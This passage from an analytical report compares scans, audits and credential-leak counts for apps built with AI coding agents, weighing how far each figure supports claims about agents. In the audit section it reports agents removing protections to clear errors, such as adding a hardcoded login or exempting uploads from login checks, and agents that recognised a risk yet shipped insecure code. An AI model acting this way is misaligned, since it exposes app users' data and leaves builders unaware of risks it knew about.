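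UpGuard, which sells tools for monitoring security risks, published a broader scan on 23 September 2026. Its researchers collected about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase. The domains came from a commercial index of the software that websites run and a Google dataset of sites Chrome users visit, according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, a page that advertises a competing scanner. The researchers tested whether each site's public key gave access to a table with a very common name, usually used for user accounts. They found 16,326 databases with readable tables, about 5% of the domains.

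This test comes closer to detecting a real fault than Crissy Field's first-load count, because it queries data the page may never have requested and because few owners want to publish their table of users. It could still miss a database with an open table of invoices and a well-protected table of users, although Antipov notes that the researchers sometimes found a different readable table when the usual one did not exist. The 5% figure is therefore probably too low as an estimate of databases with some readable table, but it could be too high or too low for databases that leak private data.

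For most of these databases, UpGuard inferred what kind of data the tables were likely to hold from their structure and field names, without downloading the contents. It found signs of personal data in 9,104 databases, or 56% of the readable ones. A smaller share had fields for passwords or login tokens, and a few had fields that looked like bank card details. A field called "email" shows that the builder planned to store email addresses, but the table may be empty or contain only made-up records. Abbi Labs omits this caveat and writes that the 9,104 databases "held personal data".

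There is a real trade-off here. Researchers who read every row could say exactly how many leaks they had found, but they would have to go through the private data of a great many strangers to do it. UpGuard settled for confirming a handful of cases and notifying the owners of the apps where it confirmed a substantial exposure:

- A service for creators of adult content exposed records on 65,467 users, including names, dates of birth, details from identity documents and payment details, along with more than 100,000 private messages.
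- A service that receives one-time codes exposed more than 100,000 text messages, some of them ordinary conversations between people unconnected with it.
- A parking company exposed the phone numbers, number plates and visit histories of more than 100,000 customers, plus notes by its staff.
- A service for people moving to Canada exposed almost 5,000 client records, with 884 passwords in readable form.
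- A database connected with the consular service of an African country exposed personal details and addresses of 25,000 people.

These cases show that some of the exposures are serious. UpGuard presumably did not pick the cases at random, so we can't infer from them what a typical exposure looks like.

The scans also don't show who built the apps. Loupia (2026), in the French news article *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that UpGuard's researchers blame apps designed by AI coding agents. Antipov more cautiously attributes the exposures to mistakes in the apps' settings, "including" in projects that developers made with AI assistants. The sample can support only Antipov's account. UpGuard selected sites because they use Supabase, which professional programmers also use, with or without an agent. Neither its selection nor its test distinguishes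 apps written by agents from apps written by people.

UpGuard's result doesn't show whether agent-built apps are exposed more often than other apps. That would take estimates of the agent-built share of both the 16,326 exposed apps and all 300,000 sites. For example, suppose agents built 60% of the exposed apps. If they also built 60% of all the sites, both groups would have the same exposure rate of about 5%. If they built only 30% of all the sites, their rate would be about 11%, compared with about 3% for everyone else.

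Agents quite plausibly contribute a good deal to the exposures, since they often create tables by command and so miss the dashboard's protection. However, a human programmer who worked by command got the same open table. The default therefore explains why exposures are common, but not why agents would cause more of them than people do.

### Red Access, Escape, Helm and a 98% headline

Red Access counted 380,000 public items on four services, and about 5,000 of them caused concern. Some reports describe these as apps with no login, others as apps that exposed sensitive data. Axios, which got the figure from the company, supports the second description and mentions medical records, financial data and internal documents of Fortune 500 companies. An app without a login may contain nothing sensitive, and requiring a login does not guarantee that the database is protected, so medical records can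 still leak through it.

On this reading, about 1.3% of the public items held sensitive corporate data. That is the lowest share in any of these scans of AI-built apps, but the denominator is also the least clearly defined. An "asset" may be a full application or a single page, and Netlify, one of the four services, also hosts sites that people wrote by hand. Red Access searched for publicly accessible items and then checked them for sensitive content. This method finds carelessness of any kind, but it could easily miss a database that leaks behind a working login screen.

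Escape, a company that sells automated security testing, reported more than 2,000 serious vulnerabilities in a scan published in October 2025. A summary by OffSeq, a site that tracks security threats, adds 400 exposed secrets and 175 instances of personal data. Some reports say the scan covered 1,400 apps, and others say 5,600. Escape's *Methodology* lists more than 4,000 Lovable apps, about 449 from Create.xyz, about 159 from Base44, and smaller samples from Vibe Studio and Bolt.new. The three stated figures total roughly 4,600 apps at discovery. Escape then removed duplicates, dead sites and landing pages that weren't really applications. The total before filtering could plausibly have been 5,600, and 1,400 could be the number left afterwards, but Escape's figures don't confirm either.

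Using 5,600 apps as the total gives one instance of personal data for every 32 apps, and using 1,400 gives one for every eight. The share of affected apps could be lower, because one app can account for several instances. OffSeq describes the 400 secrets as sensitive tokens and API keys in browser code, which could also cover public keys that belong there. Escape gathered part of its sample from posts on Reddit, where builders often show unfinished work. Nearly nine in ten of the apps in its three stated figures came from Lovable, so the results are mainly evidence about Lovable apps in 2025, much like Palmer and Low's earlier finding of 170 out of 1,645.

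Christopher Helm found a much higher rate when he examined 670 German websites in May 2026. According to Cornelißen, almost half of the Supabase databases were open. Cornelißen's description doesn't make clear whether all 670 sites used Supabase, or what Helm counted as open. If a single readable table was enough, many of these databases may have been open on purpose. Helm's rate is about nine times UpGuard's 5%, a difference too large to explain by German builders being unusually careless. Helm may have tested more tables per site, or started with sites that already looked suspicious.

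Cornelißen concludes from Crissy Field's scan that little has changed since Helm's. That may be right, but the two scans can't establish it, because Crissy Field's projects come from a period that began five months before Helm's results appeared, and the scans used different samples and quite possibly different definitions.

Symbiotic Security, a vendor, tested 1,072 vibe-coded sites and announced that 98% of them, all but 26, had at least one security flaw. That figure counts any flaw, and a company selling a scanner has a reason to lead with it. Only 39 sites (3.6%) had tables that anyone holding the public key could read in full, which is the better measure of how many of these apps expose their data to strangers.

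The same vendor reports that 172 of the sites let anyone delete records, more than four times as many as let anyone read whole tables. This could be true, but it would be strange for so many builders to leave deletion more open than reading. The test may be flawed. A blocked deletion, like the blocked change to user A's note, typically raises no error, so a scanner that treats the absence of an error as success would count a protected table as open. A scanner can't responsibly check this by deleting other people's data, but a site's owner can check it by trying to delete a test record.

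### The Firebase scan of 2024

People were leaving hosted backends open before coding agents could build whole apps. In early 2024 three security researchers, who go by Logykk, Eva and MrBruh, found a flaw in the Firebase setup of Chattr, a hiring service. They could create an administrator account and use it to see billing information, refund payments and hire people. Chattr fixed the problem a day after they reported it, according to SecurityWeek, and the three then looked for other sites with the same weakness.

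Candid.Technology's *Firebase vulnerability leaked 19 million plaintext passwords of 900 sites* reports that researchers scanned more than five million domains and found 916 websites with missing or faulty security rules. Malwarebytes' *19 million plaintext passwords exposed by incorrectly configured Firebase instances* (2024) gives the same count. It adds that, according to one researcher, most of the sites also let strangers change the data, and that one site belonged to a bank. Other reports round the number of sites to 900. The exposed databases held about 125 million user records. Vumetric's *Don't be like these 900+ websites and expose millions of passwords* (2024) recalls a similar earlier incident in which 24,000 Android apps exposed data.

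Some of these developers may have used an AI assistant that suggested lines of code, but in March 2024 agents were not yet building and publishing apps for people who couldn't program. The cause was the same as with Supabase, and Willison (2024), in *18th March 2024*, found it unsurprising that many development teams get Firebase's security rules wrong. The scan is good evidence that human programmers also misconfigure databases that browsers query directly, so an open database is not by itself a sign that an agent built the app.

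The Firebase scan cannot show whether humans make the mistake more or less often, because the number of Firebase users in the sample is unknown. The 916 sites are less than 0.02% of the five million domains scanned, but those domains included an unknown number of sites that had never used Firebase. UpGuard's 5% is a share of sites that showed signs of using Supabase. If 1% of the five million domains used Firebase, the failure rate among Firebase sites would be just under 2%, which is lower than UpGuard's. If only 0.2% did, it would be 9%, which is higher.

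The Firebase sites exposed much more data on average, around 136,000 user records per site, though a few very large sites may account for much of that. Many AI-built apps have few or no users. Counting exposed apps rather than affected people therefore makes the recent problem look larger relative to the older one.

Willison notes that only 24% of the owners whom the researchers contacted fixed the fault, so an open database can evidently stay open long after someone reports it. This makes every scan harder to interpret, because a scan finds all the apps that are open on a given day, whatever their age. A count from September 2026 includes tables created in 2023, and it would stay high for a while even if every agent had started writing perfect access rules that summer.

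### What a fair comparison would need

Side by side, the scans look like this. The percentages follow from the counts in the two middle columns.

| Scan | What the researchers looked at | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects that use Supabase | 24,664 that sent records without a login | 71% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | The same 34,545 projects | 7,403 whose records included email addresses | 21% |
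| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | 16,326 readable databases | About 5% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | The same domains | 9,104 databases with signs of personal data | About 3% |
| Red Access, May 2026 | 380,000 public items | About 5,000 with sensitive corporate data | About 1% |
| Helm, May 2026 | 670 German websites | Open Supabase databases | Almost half |
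| Firebase scan, March 2024 | More than five million domains | 916 sites with missing or faulty rules | Under 0.02% |

The rows differ in what the researchers sampled and what they counted, so the last column shouldn't be read as a ranking or as a trend over time. Those differences are large enough to hide any effect of who wrote the code.

Testing whether agents configure access worse than people do would require comparing agent-built and human-built apps sampled in the same way from the same source. The apps would need to do similar work, use the same backend, and date from the same months, since Supabase's defaults changed during 2026. A booking system has far more data to leak than a portfolio page, so if people use agents mainly for booking systems, agents will look worse for that reason alone.

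The researchers would then have to find out who wrote the access rules, which is harder than finding out who made the app. An address on an app builder's domain is a fair hint that an agent helped build the app, but users can edit the code or change the database settings themselves. Apps hosted elsewhere often show no visible sign of an agent's involvement. A programmer may have written the pages by hand and let an agent set up the database, or the other way round.

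Both groups should get the same test, and it should be better than the ones most scans have used. It should try every table both signed out and signed in as someone who doesn't own the data, as Supabase advises developers to do. Researchers would also have to decide which tables the owner means to be public, either by asking the owner or by having people judge a random sample without knowing who built each app. For an outside scan, testing while signed in means creating accounts on strangers' sites, which raises legal and ethical problems, so the study would probably need the owners' consent. That brings back a selection problem, because owners who agree to a security test are likely to be more careful than those who don't.

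The builder's skill is harder to separate. Lovable says that 80% of its builders come from non-technical backgrounds, whereas the people who set up Firebase for a bank were presumably programmers. If Lovable apps leak more often, the agent might be worse than a programmer at writing access rules, or it might be just as good but used by people who wouldn't notice its mistakes. Comparing novices who use agents with programmers who use them would help separate these explanations. It would help little to compare novices with and without an agent, since a novice without one would have built nothing.

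Even if agents write access rules as well as programmers do, they could still increase the amount of exposed data by increasing the number of apps. If the failure rate stays at 5% while the number of apps grows tenfold, there are ten times as many open databases. The scans are better suited to measuring this growth than to judging the agents, but only if someone repeats them every few months with the same method.

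## An audit of 200 deployed apps and the causes it found

An external scan shows what an app exposes to a stranger, but it can't show whether anyone wrote code to control that access, or who wrote it. Source code can help answer both questions if the project's history is public, because the history records every change and often whether a person or an agent made it.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) audited the code of 200 live web apps that coding agents had written almost entirely. It confirmed 1,186 exploitable faults and rated 65.8% of them critical or high in severity. At least one fault was present in 182 of the apps (91%). In one app, a platform for healthcare providers, broken access control exposed a large volume of customer information, and another fault let an outsider take full control of the server.

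### Choosing apps that an agent wrote

The audit searched GitHub for traces that two tools leave in a project. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, leaves a settings folder, and Lovable leaves a line of metadata in the web page. The search returned 74,800 repositories. The audit then excluded very small and very large projects, tutorials, and projects with almost no documentation. Each repository needed at least 500 lines of code and ten commits (recorded changes). These filters left 38,078 repositories.

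The researchers then checked who had written each app. The first commit had to come from an agent, as did at least 90% of all commits and at least 90% of the lines of code. They could identify agent commits because both tools usually sign them. They chose 90% after inspecting repositories, because people had still written some of the real logic in projects below that level. A stricter limit would have excluded projects where people had only edited the description or updated outside packages. In all, 9,041 apps passed, including 8,695 web apps. Of these web apps, 984 had a working public address, and the researchers drew their 200 at random from that group.

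The audit drew its 200 apps at random, an advantage over most of the scans, which tested whatever a web archive or a showcase happened to contain. The 91% should therefore be within about four percentage points of what the same audit would find across all 984 apps. It is a weaker guide to AI-built apps in general, because the 984 are an unusual group.

The 90% rule, for instance, skews the sample towards apps that nobody corrected. Two commits by a hired programmer would exclude a project with ten commits, and those two might have added the missing access rules. The rule suits a study of vibe coding, but the result doesn't describe agents supervised by a programmer. The signatures are also imperfect evidence, because if a person edits a file by hand and asks the agent to commit it, the agent appears to have written the edit.

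### From 11,150 reports to 1,186 faults

AI agents did most of the searching. Deng and colleagues used two coding agents: GitHub Copilot, running OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, and Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. They ran each with two sets of security instructions, so every app was audited four times. One set came from OpenAI, and the other is a popular public collection that also uses conventional scanning tools. In each audit, a lead agent identified the technologies the app used and called on sub-agents that specialised in them. The 800 audits took 128 hours of computing time, or nearly 40 minutes per app, and produced 11,150 reports of faults.

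Many of these were duplicates, since the four audits often described the same fault in different words. With help from AI agents, the researchers merged the duplicates and kept only faults that an agent's commit had introduced, which left 2,125 candidates. A validation agent then traced whether a user's input could reach the weak point, looked for protections along the way, and tried to build a harmless test against the live app. This left 1,287 candidates. Two of the researchers, both with security expertise, independently read the code and examined the live site for each one. They counted only the 1,186 faults that both judged exploitable.

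The validation agent rejected 39% of the candidates, and the two human reviewers rejected 8% of the rest. The second figure is low, perhaps because the agent was accurate, or perhaps because people who start from a detailed report tend to agree with it. Including some of the agent's rejected candidates, unmarked, in the human review would show which. In an earlier version of the paper, Deng and colleagues report that agreement between reviewers was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but two reviewers who rely on the same report can also make the same mistake. Testing on the live sites protects better against false alarms, because a successful test is strong evidence that the flaw exists.

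None of these steps can recover a fault that all four audits missed. To check for missed faults, the researchers ran a blind audit of 20 repositories and tried their method on a practice app with known faults, where it found 95.7% of them. The practice app was probably the easier test, because such apps tend to contain textbook mistakes and the models may well have seen published solutions during training. An ordinary app has no published solutions, and whether user A may see user B's invoice depends on what the app is for. The 20 repositories are closer to ordinary apps, but they are too few to reveal a rare kind of miss. The total of 1,186 is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

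### How common the access faults were

Broken access control appeared in 64% of the apps and authentication failures in 51.5%, so at least 15.5% had both. Injection, in which an app treats a visitor's input as code or a command, affected 54%.

The 64% is the most useful of these numbers for judging who can read an app's data, but it doesn't measure how many apps leak private data. For example, Deng and colleagues list a fault in a message-board app that lets anyone trigger the function that recalculates trending hashtags and writes the result to the database. The agent should have restricted this function, but the fault exposes no private data. A deployed app may also be a demonstration with invented records and no users, so even a severe fault in it harms nobody yet.

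The 64% is also consistent with UpGuard's much lower 5%. UpGuard tried to access one commonly named table without logging in, whereas the audit covered all the code, including functions whose flaws appear only when a signed-in user requests someone else's record.

The numbers also changed considerably when the authors revised the paper:

| | Earlier version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Apps in the full collection | 10,517 | 9,041 |
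| Confirmed faults in 200 apps | 1,471 | 1,186 |
| Apps with at least one fault | 90% | 91% |
| Faults rated critical or high | 76.7% | 65.8% |
| Apps with broken access control | 75.5% | 64% |
| Apps with authentication failures | 42.5% | 51.5% |

The share of apps with at least one fault barely changed between the two versions. The share with broken access control fell by 11.5 points, which is more than chance would usually produce between two random samples of 200. Some of that difference must come from how the apps were chosen or how the faults were judged and sorted. Cryptographic failures, the category that included most exposed secrets, affected 63% of apps in the earlier version but are not among the three categories highlighted in the later one. "Well over half the apps" is a safe reading of the access-control result, but the exact percentage depends on judgments that another team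 might make differently.

The earlier version also compared its results with OWASP's figures for software in general, used as a stand-in for human-led development. OWASP's figure for broken access control is 3.74%, while the study's is 75.5%, about twenty times as high. This comparison is very weak. OWASP's percentage appears to be an average across the individual weaknesses in the category, and such an average is much lower than the share of apps with at least one of them. OWASP also compiled it from other organisations' tests, few of which are likely to have included four AI audits of the full source code. Without human-written apps that went through the same audit, the study can't show whether agents do worse than programmers.

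### Checks that nobody wrote

Most of the 339 access-control faults were in ordinary program code. Deng and colleagues place 261 (77%) in the backend, 77 in code that runs in the browser, and only one in configuration.

Most of these misconfigurations are missing code, not settings with wrong values that somebody could find in a list and correct. The agent wrote a function that reads or changes data and left out the check on who is calling it. In one app, for example, the function that tags many items at once has no login check, although the neighbouring functions have one. A function elsewhere in the same app does not check which customer's data it is working on, so one customer can manipulate another's.

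Stamos advises not letting users query the database directly. The app then doesn't depend on row-level security, but every function that fetches data needs an authorization check, and agents leave those out too. This may still be the better design, since a programmer can review all the checks in one codebase.

The audit doesn't specify how it classified database access rules, so it is unclear how much of the 261 reflects problems in server programs. A missing or overly broad rule could reasonably count as backend, because the database enforces it on a server, or equally as configuration, because the developer attaches it to a table rather than writing it into the app's own functions.

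Configuration seems the less likely choice. The paper cites CVE-2025-48757 in its introduction, and Lovable is one of its two sources of apps. It would be surprising if 200 such apps contained only one faulty access rule. Projects often keep the commands that create their tables and rules in the repository, where the auditing agents could have read them. In the earlier version of the paper, one reason given for dismissing a report is that row-level security makes up for a missing check in the app, so the authors considered the rules at least some of the time.

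The audit may also have missed some faulty rules. If an owner changed a rule in Supabase's dashboard, the repository wouldn't record it, and the auditing agents would have judged the app by outdated rules. The tests against live apps could reveal the mismatch only where the agents already suspected a fault. Splitting the 261 into missing server checks and faulty database rules would settle the question, and the audit's dataset should make that possible.

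A missing access rule is also a check that nobody wrote, so the main finding holds either way. The distinction matters more for repairs, because a scanner that inspects the database can find a table without rules but can't detect a server function that doesn't check the caller.

### Eight ways the faults arose

To find the causes, two authors read each piece of faulty code, the commits that produced it and the comments around it. Each described the cause of the fault in their own words, and they then merged their descriptions into eight failure modes.

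| Failure mode | What happened | Faults | Share | Share in earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | The code lacks a protection that the request never mentioned | 658 | 55.5% | 43.9% |
| Demo-oriented design | The agent built something that was good enough to show | 174 | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Incomplete change propagation | A protection covers some parts of the code but not others | 110 | 9.3% | 12.6% |
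| Function-fix side effects | The agent weakened a protection to make a feature work | 100 | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| User-dependent security | Safety relied on a step left to the user | 72 | 6.1% | 4.6% |
| Forgotten obligations | A temporary gap stayed in the finished app | 50 | 4.2% | 6.9% |
| Hallucination | The code relies on something that doesn't exist | 13 | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Insecure instructions | The agent followed an unsafe instruction | 9 | 0.8% | 0.7% |

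**Unstated security requirements.** People who ask for an app rarely ask for it to hash stored passwords, sanitize input, or check permissions on the server. The app works without these protections, so nobody notices they are missing. The unrestricted hashtag function, for example, does what the user wanted, and only someone who asks who else could call it would see a problem.

In **demo-oriented design**, the weak security mechanism is part of the plan from the start. One app kept users' access tokens for another service in the browser's storage, in an encoding that anyone can reverse, which was described in the code as suitable for a demonstration. Another stored the signed-in user's details in the browser, including an administrator flag that any user could change, and relied on that flag to decide what the user could do.

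**Incomplete change propagation** takes two forms. In the first, the agent adds a protection to new code but not to existing code. In one video-processing app, the agent wrote a check for a valid key and applied it to a new group of functions, but left 11 existing functions open. In the second, the codebase already has the protection and the agent adds a new function without it. In both cases, a reviewer who looks only at the latest change may see sound code.

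**Function-fix side effects** occur when an agent clears an error by removing the protection that caused it. In one app, login through Supabase had stopped working, so the agent added a second login with a hardcoded email address and password, and a comment that Supabase's login was broken. In another, the agent got uploads working by adding the upload function to a list of addresses exempt from the login check. The empty notes page described earlier could lead an agent to make the same kind of repair.

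**User-dependent security.** A message-board app could save database backups as files in the project folder. The agent seems to have assumed that the user would keep these files out of the public repository, but the user published them, exposing names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. This example does not clearly meet the audit's rule that an agent must have introduced every fault, since, according to the audit, the user committed the files. The app also uses publicly known default secret keys if the user doesn't supply any.

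The clearest example of a forgotten obligation is a sign-in function that finds a user by email address and logs them in without checking a password. According to a comment in the code, the check was to be added once the users table had a password field. Nobody added it, so the live app accepted anyone who entered a registered address.

**Hallucination.** One agent tried to encrypt stored secrets with a function that doesn't exist in the library it was using. The call failed every time, but the surrounding code caught the error without reporting it, and the app kept running without encryption. The audit found only 13 such faults, probably because most invented functions break the app visibly and someone fixes them.

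Some flaws came from insecure instructions. In one project, the agent followed written instructions to disguise an OpenAI key by shifting its letters and then publish it with the code. In the message-board app, the login page accepted any password for certain email addresses.

The audit sorts these eight modes into three groups. The largest, knowledge defects, covers 752 faults (63%) in which neither the agent nor the user recognised a requirement. Its modes are hidden rules, hallucination, insecure instructions and user-dependent security. Another 274 faults came from putting a working feature ahead of safety, and 160 from losing track of a requirement as the project grew.

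### How much the causes can bear

Some of these modes leave quite good evidence in the code. An unfinished password check leaves a note, and an incomplete change leaves protected functions next to unprotected ones. But a missed hidden security rule usually leaves no evidence. If a check never existed and no comment mentions it, the reviewers have little choice but to conclude that the agent didn't think of it. The largest group therefore probably includes faults whose cause is unknown as well as those caused by a gap in knowledge.

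The code alone can't establish that these faults are knowledge defects. An agent may have known about the risk and said nothing, and in the paper's replay experiment agents sometimes recognised a risk and shipped the insecure code anyway. The user may also have told the agent in the chat to leave out the login. Repositories don't normally contain the chat, so the audit could identify an insecure instruction only where someone had saved it in the project or a comment referred to it. The paper acknowledges that this keeps the count of nine low.

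The boundaries between the groups are also unclear. The paper gives server-side checks as an example of a hidden security rule, yet it classifies the app that trusted an administrator flag in the browser under demo-oriented design. Either label would be defensible. The function-fix group also fell from 213 faults to 100 between the two versions of the paper, a much sharper drop than in the total. The difference between 8% and 15% is therefore a poor basis for deciding where to spend money on prevention. The finding that missing requirements are the most common cause is more reliable, because it holds by a wide margin in both versions.

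A model that tends to miss a requirement when writing code may also miss it when auditing code. That is a risk here because Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out half the audits and many of the apps came from Claude Code. The audits with OpenAI's model reduce this risk but don't remove it, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same material. Such errors would hide faults, so they can't explain why the audit found so many.

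The study covers only public repositories, which could bias the results in either direction. People who publish their code may be more experienced than the typical Lovable customer, and those who use a command-line tool such as Claude Code almost certainly are. But publishing code also creates some faults, such as the exposed backup files with users' details, which would have been far less dangerous in a private project. The study also includes no apps from Replit or Base44. Base44's shared login system shows that an app builder can make important security decisions outside the code that a customer's agent writes.

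### Other audits and scans

Deng and colleagues knew of no earlier study of real vibe-coded apps. The closest study, *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), used an AI security scanner on seven early products of 500 to 6,000 lines of code. It lists missing authentication checks and secrets written into the code among the main problems. Seven products are enough to show that such faults occur in young projects, but too few to show how often.

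Escape's scan of live apps covered more apps than the audit but tested them less deeply. It found just over 2,000 vulnerabilities in 5,600 web applications, or about 0.36 per app, whereas the audit found 5.9 per app. This sixteenfold gap is mostly due to the method. Escape tested passively to avoid disturbing the apps, found most faults without logging in, and kept only findings it could confirm with high confidence. It describes its results as a lower bound. It also excluded sites that looked educational or health-related, for legal and ethical reasons, so it would have skipped an app like the healthcare platform. The faults it reports, such as missing row-level security and powerful Supabase keys in browser code, are visible to outsiders.

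Symbiotic Security found critical flaws in 16% of the apps it scanned. The 172 sites where its test indicated that anyone could delete records also make up 16% of those scanned. If these are the same sites, the doubts about the deletion test also apply to the critical-flaw figure.

How researchers count faults also affects which kind appears most common. The controlled study *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) confirmed 75 findings, of which 48 were misconfigurations and 11 concerned access control. Settings of the containers, the packaged environments in which the apps ran, inflated the misconfiguration count. Access control's share was about twice as high in the audit (339 of 1,186, or 29%), but this difference is weak evidence about the agents because the counting methods differed.

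Injection flaws affected more than half the apps in the audit but barely appeared in a test by the security company Xint. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe-Coded Apps Riddled With Exploitable Security Flaws*, Xint had AI build new apps for the test, move an older one to a modern design, and harden it, then scanned each app for 30 minutes. Of the 434 flaws it found, 88 concerned authorization, the second largest group. Xint took the scarcity of injection flaws as a sign that the models had improved.

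Both results could be right. Xint's apps were new, while the audited apps had accumulated in public repositories and some came from older models. But Xint examined only a handful of apps, while Deng and colleagues examined 200 that different people had requested in different ways. The largest group of flaws Xint found, 93 that could let someone overload an app, also has little counterpart in the audit. The earlier version of the paper excluded missing rate limits unless someone could exploit them directly.

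The two studies' findings are more consistent on app size. Flaws that let users reach other people's records made up 11% of all flaws in Xint's small new apps and 28% in its larger one. However, the larger app was also the converted one, so its size may not be the reason. In the earlier version of the audit, the average number of flaws of all kinds rose from about 2 in apps of up to 2,000 lines to 13 in apps of more than 100,000. The number per thousand lines fell from 1.62 to 0.06, possibly because larger apps repeat more harmless code or because the auditing agents miss more when they have more to read.

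## Leaked keys and recorded vulnerabilities in public repositories

The audit of 200 apps used the marks that coding agents leave in a project's history to select apps that were at least 90% agent-written. Other researchers use the same marks to study individual commits across all of GitHub, so they cover far more code but know much less about each project. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, has used these marks to compare how often people and agents publish keys. A lab at Georgia Tech uses them to trace published vulnerabilities back to AI tools.

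### The marks agents leave, and the ones they don't

When Claude Code makes a commit, it normally adds a line that names Claude as co-author, while its user remains the main author. Some other agents commit from their own accounts or add a phrase such as "Generated by Replit" to the message. Others leave only a settings or instruction file in the project. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for all of these marks. They found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in data up to autumn 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account would have found 28,154.

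Even a combined search misses much of the agents' work. OpenAI's Codex usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone then merges into the project. An earlier census counted 814,522 pull requests from Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 of its commits, because merging often combines a pull request into a single commit and drops the agent's name. Users can also turn the marks off. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found instruction files that forbid the agent to sign its commits. More than 40% of the projects where they found signs of an agent had no marked commits.

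An instruction file is weaker evidence than a co-author line that an agent wrote a particular piece of code, because it shows only that someone prepared the project for an agent. Khosravani and Mockus found commits marked as Claude's in only 63.6% of the projects that had Claude's files.

Commits can be wrongly marked as AI-assisted. TechRadar reports that in 2026 Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, began naming Copilot as co-author of commits, including some by developers who hadn't used it, and that Microsoft reversed the change after complaints. Even a correct mark doesn't show whether the agent or its user put a password into the commit.

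### GitGuardian's count of leaked credentials

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. These are passwords, API keys and other credentials written directly into code or a settings file. Deleting one from the current code doesn't help much because it stays in the project's history, so the owner has to cancel the credential itself. But 64% of the credentials that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026.

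GitGuardian's total for leaked credentials is poor evidence for its claim that AI is fuelling the leaks. Public commits grew by 43% in 2025 and active developers by 33%, so the number of leaked credentials per developer hardly changed, and the number per commit fell by about 6%. Leaks have grown 1.6 times as fast as the developer population since 2021, as GitGuardian points out, but by its yearly figures nearly all of that gap had opened before 2025, when coding agents spread.

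GitGuardian classed a commit as AI-assisted if it came from a known AI account or had a co-author line naming an AI tool. Its closer look at Claude Code found that 3.2% of commits with Claude as co-author leaked a credential in 2025, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. The Claude co-authored commits made up 0.4% of the commits scanned and 0.9% of the leaks.

In GitGuardian's monthly figures, Claude Code's rate peaked at 31 leaked credentials per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, and fell to 13 by December, about the same as the human rate. These figures conflict with the yearly rate of 3.2%, or 32 per 1,000, because a yearly average can't be higher than the highest month. It should be well below the peak, since roughly a quarter of the year's Claude Code commits came in December. GitGuardian doesn't explain the mismatch, but the two series may treat commits with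 several credentials differently. The company's headline is "twice the baseline", but it is probably more accurate to say that Claude Code had a higher rate than humans in mid-2025 and that the gap had closed by the end of the year.

GitGuardian links the fall to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, but says the surrounding workflow may have improved instead. The rate had already started falling after August, so the new model can't be the whole reason.

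### Other reasons for the gap

Claude Code's commits were also longer. From April they averaged about twice as many lines as human ones, and a commit with twice the code has twice the room for a key. If both the lines and the leaks doubled, the leak rate per line was the same. The lengths had evened out by the end of the year, just when the leak rates did, which is what one would expect if size explained much of the gap. (Elsewhere the same report describes the agent's commits as still consistently larger, so this isn't certain.)

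*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions with coding agents, scanned the code before and after each commit with a program that flags suspicious code. Vibe-coded commits added 0.47 flagged problems per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for commits by people alone and 0.15 for commits where a person and an agent shared the work. These rates are per line, so longer commits can't explain the gap. The low rate for shared work suggests that a person's involvement matters more than an agent's, though people may also share the work on different kinds of tasks. The program flagged problems such as injection vulnerabilities, so the result doesn't settle the question about leaked keys.

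Some evidence on faults in general favours the agents. For each bug fix made by a person, Khosravani and Mockus checked who had last changed the file before the fix. It was Claude Code only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. But this count excludes bugs that an agent both introduced and fixed, as well as missing access rules that nobody noticed and so nobody fixed.

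Inexperience is harder to rule out. GitHub gained almost six million active developers in 2025, and someone new to programming may well publish a key with or without an agent. If beginners use Claude Code more than others, their mistakes will raise its leak rate. GitGuardian could test this by comparing the same developers' commits with and without the co-author line, ideally within the same project. GitGuardian warns against attributing the gap to the tool alone, since developers decide what to accept and publish.

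New projects also need more keys than they used to, particularly for AI services. Leaks grew fastest for OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many AI models through one account. Leaked keys for Brave Search rose by 1,255%, for Supabase by 992% and for Firecrawl, which supplies web content to AI models, by 796%. Some of this growth starts from a small base, and GitGuardian added 105 detectors for specific services during the year, so it could identify the service behind some keys it would previously have classed as generic. GitHub's filter for leaked keys also takes time to recognise new providers.

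This explains the mix of leaked keys better than the total. GitGuardian found 1,275,105 leaked credentials for AI services, 81% more than in 2024, but that rise accounts for only about 8% of the overall increase in leaks. The company thinks the real AI share is higher, because it can't match many generic passwords and tokens to a service.

Among leaked credentials, those for Supabase are the most relevant to the databases behind AI-built apps. GitGuardian found more than 248,600 of them, and its reported growth rate implies about 23,000 the year before. In its report, GitGuardian doesn't say how many were secret keys. Supabase's older public and secret keys share a format, so a scanner has to read a key's contents to tell which type it is. GitGuardian's definition of a secret should exclude public keys, but this is worth confirming before treating the figure as a count of open databases.

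Some leaks happen because users follow setup instructions. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in the settings files for these connections, 2,117 of which worked when detected. Popular setup guides show the key written directly into such a file. A careful beginner who copied the guide and then published the project would leak the key without any decision by the agent.

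### Tracing vulnerabilities back to AI tools

A scanner can recognise a key in the text of a commit, but it has no such pattern for most authorization faults. Georgia Tech SSLab's *About Vibe Security Radar* describes a different approach, which starts from vulnerabilities that somebody has already found and published. The lab, in full the Systems Software & Security Lab, works backwards from the repair:

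1. It collects advisories, which are public notices of vulnerabilities, from the CVE catalogue and similar databases.
2. It finds the commit that fixed each vulnerability.
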